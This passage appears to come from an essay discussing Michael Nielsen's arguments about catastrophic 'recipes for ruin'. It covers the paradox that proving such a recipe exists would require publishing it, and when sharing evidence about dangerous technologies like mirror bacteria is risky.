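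Someone would still have to pay for the defences. Companies provide safety well when customers suffer immediately from its absence and can see the cause, which is partly why airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Customers don't create that pressure for protection against a threat nobody has discovered. Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make such protection profitable. A superintelligence could make defences cheaper to design, but governments would probably still have to buy them.

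### The danger of proving the point

Anyone who tries to settle whether recipes for ruin exist faces what Nielsen calls a persuasion paradox. The most direct way to prove that a recipe exists is to describe it in enough detail for others to check. But a description that detailed would be the recipe, so publishing it would create the danger. Nielsen has heard an investor complain that people who fear catastrophe never describe in convincing detail how it would happen. He understands the frustration but thinks the vagueness is worth preserving.

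Even a hint can be dangerous, because a warning specific enough to persuade people also shows them where to look, as in Bostrom's story about Szilard. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said in a 1974 book that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. According to Nielsen, his remarks prompted at least two people to work on their own designs.

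Nielsen describes a second, opposite paradox, in which a convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, some people will probably say the scientists exaggerated, and nobody will be able to prove them wrong.

Nielsen says that these paradoxes hamper both sides. People who believe in recipes for ruin can't publish their best evidence, if they have any. Sceptics have nothing definite to test, and if they explain exactly why one route fails, they may tell someone what to fix. But if sceptics can prove decisively that something is impossible, they can usually publish the proof safely, as with the calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

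The lack of a published recipe therefore proves little. A claim that the details are too dangerous to share also proves little, because someone who has found nothing can say the same.

Sharing evidence of a dangerous technology is less risky when the technology is hard to build. The mirror-life scientists could publish 300 pages because their readers still faced at least a decade of difficult work. If a technology is easy to build, the idea is most of what an attacker lacks, so the evidence is most dangerous to share when people most need it.
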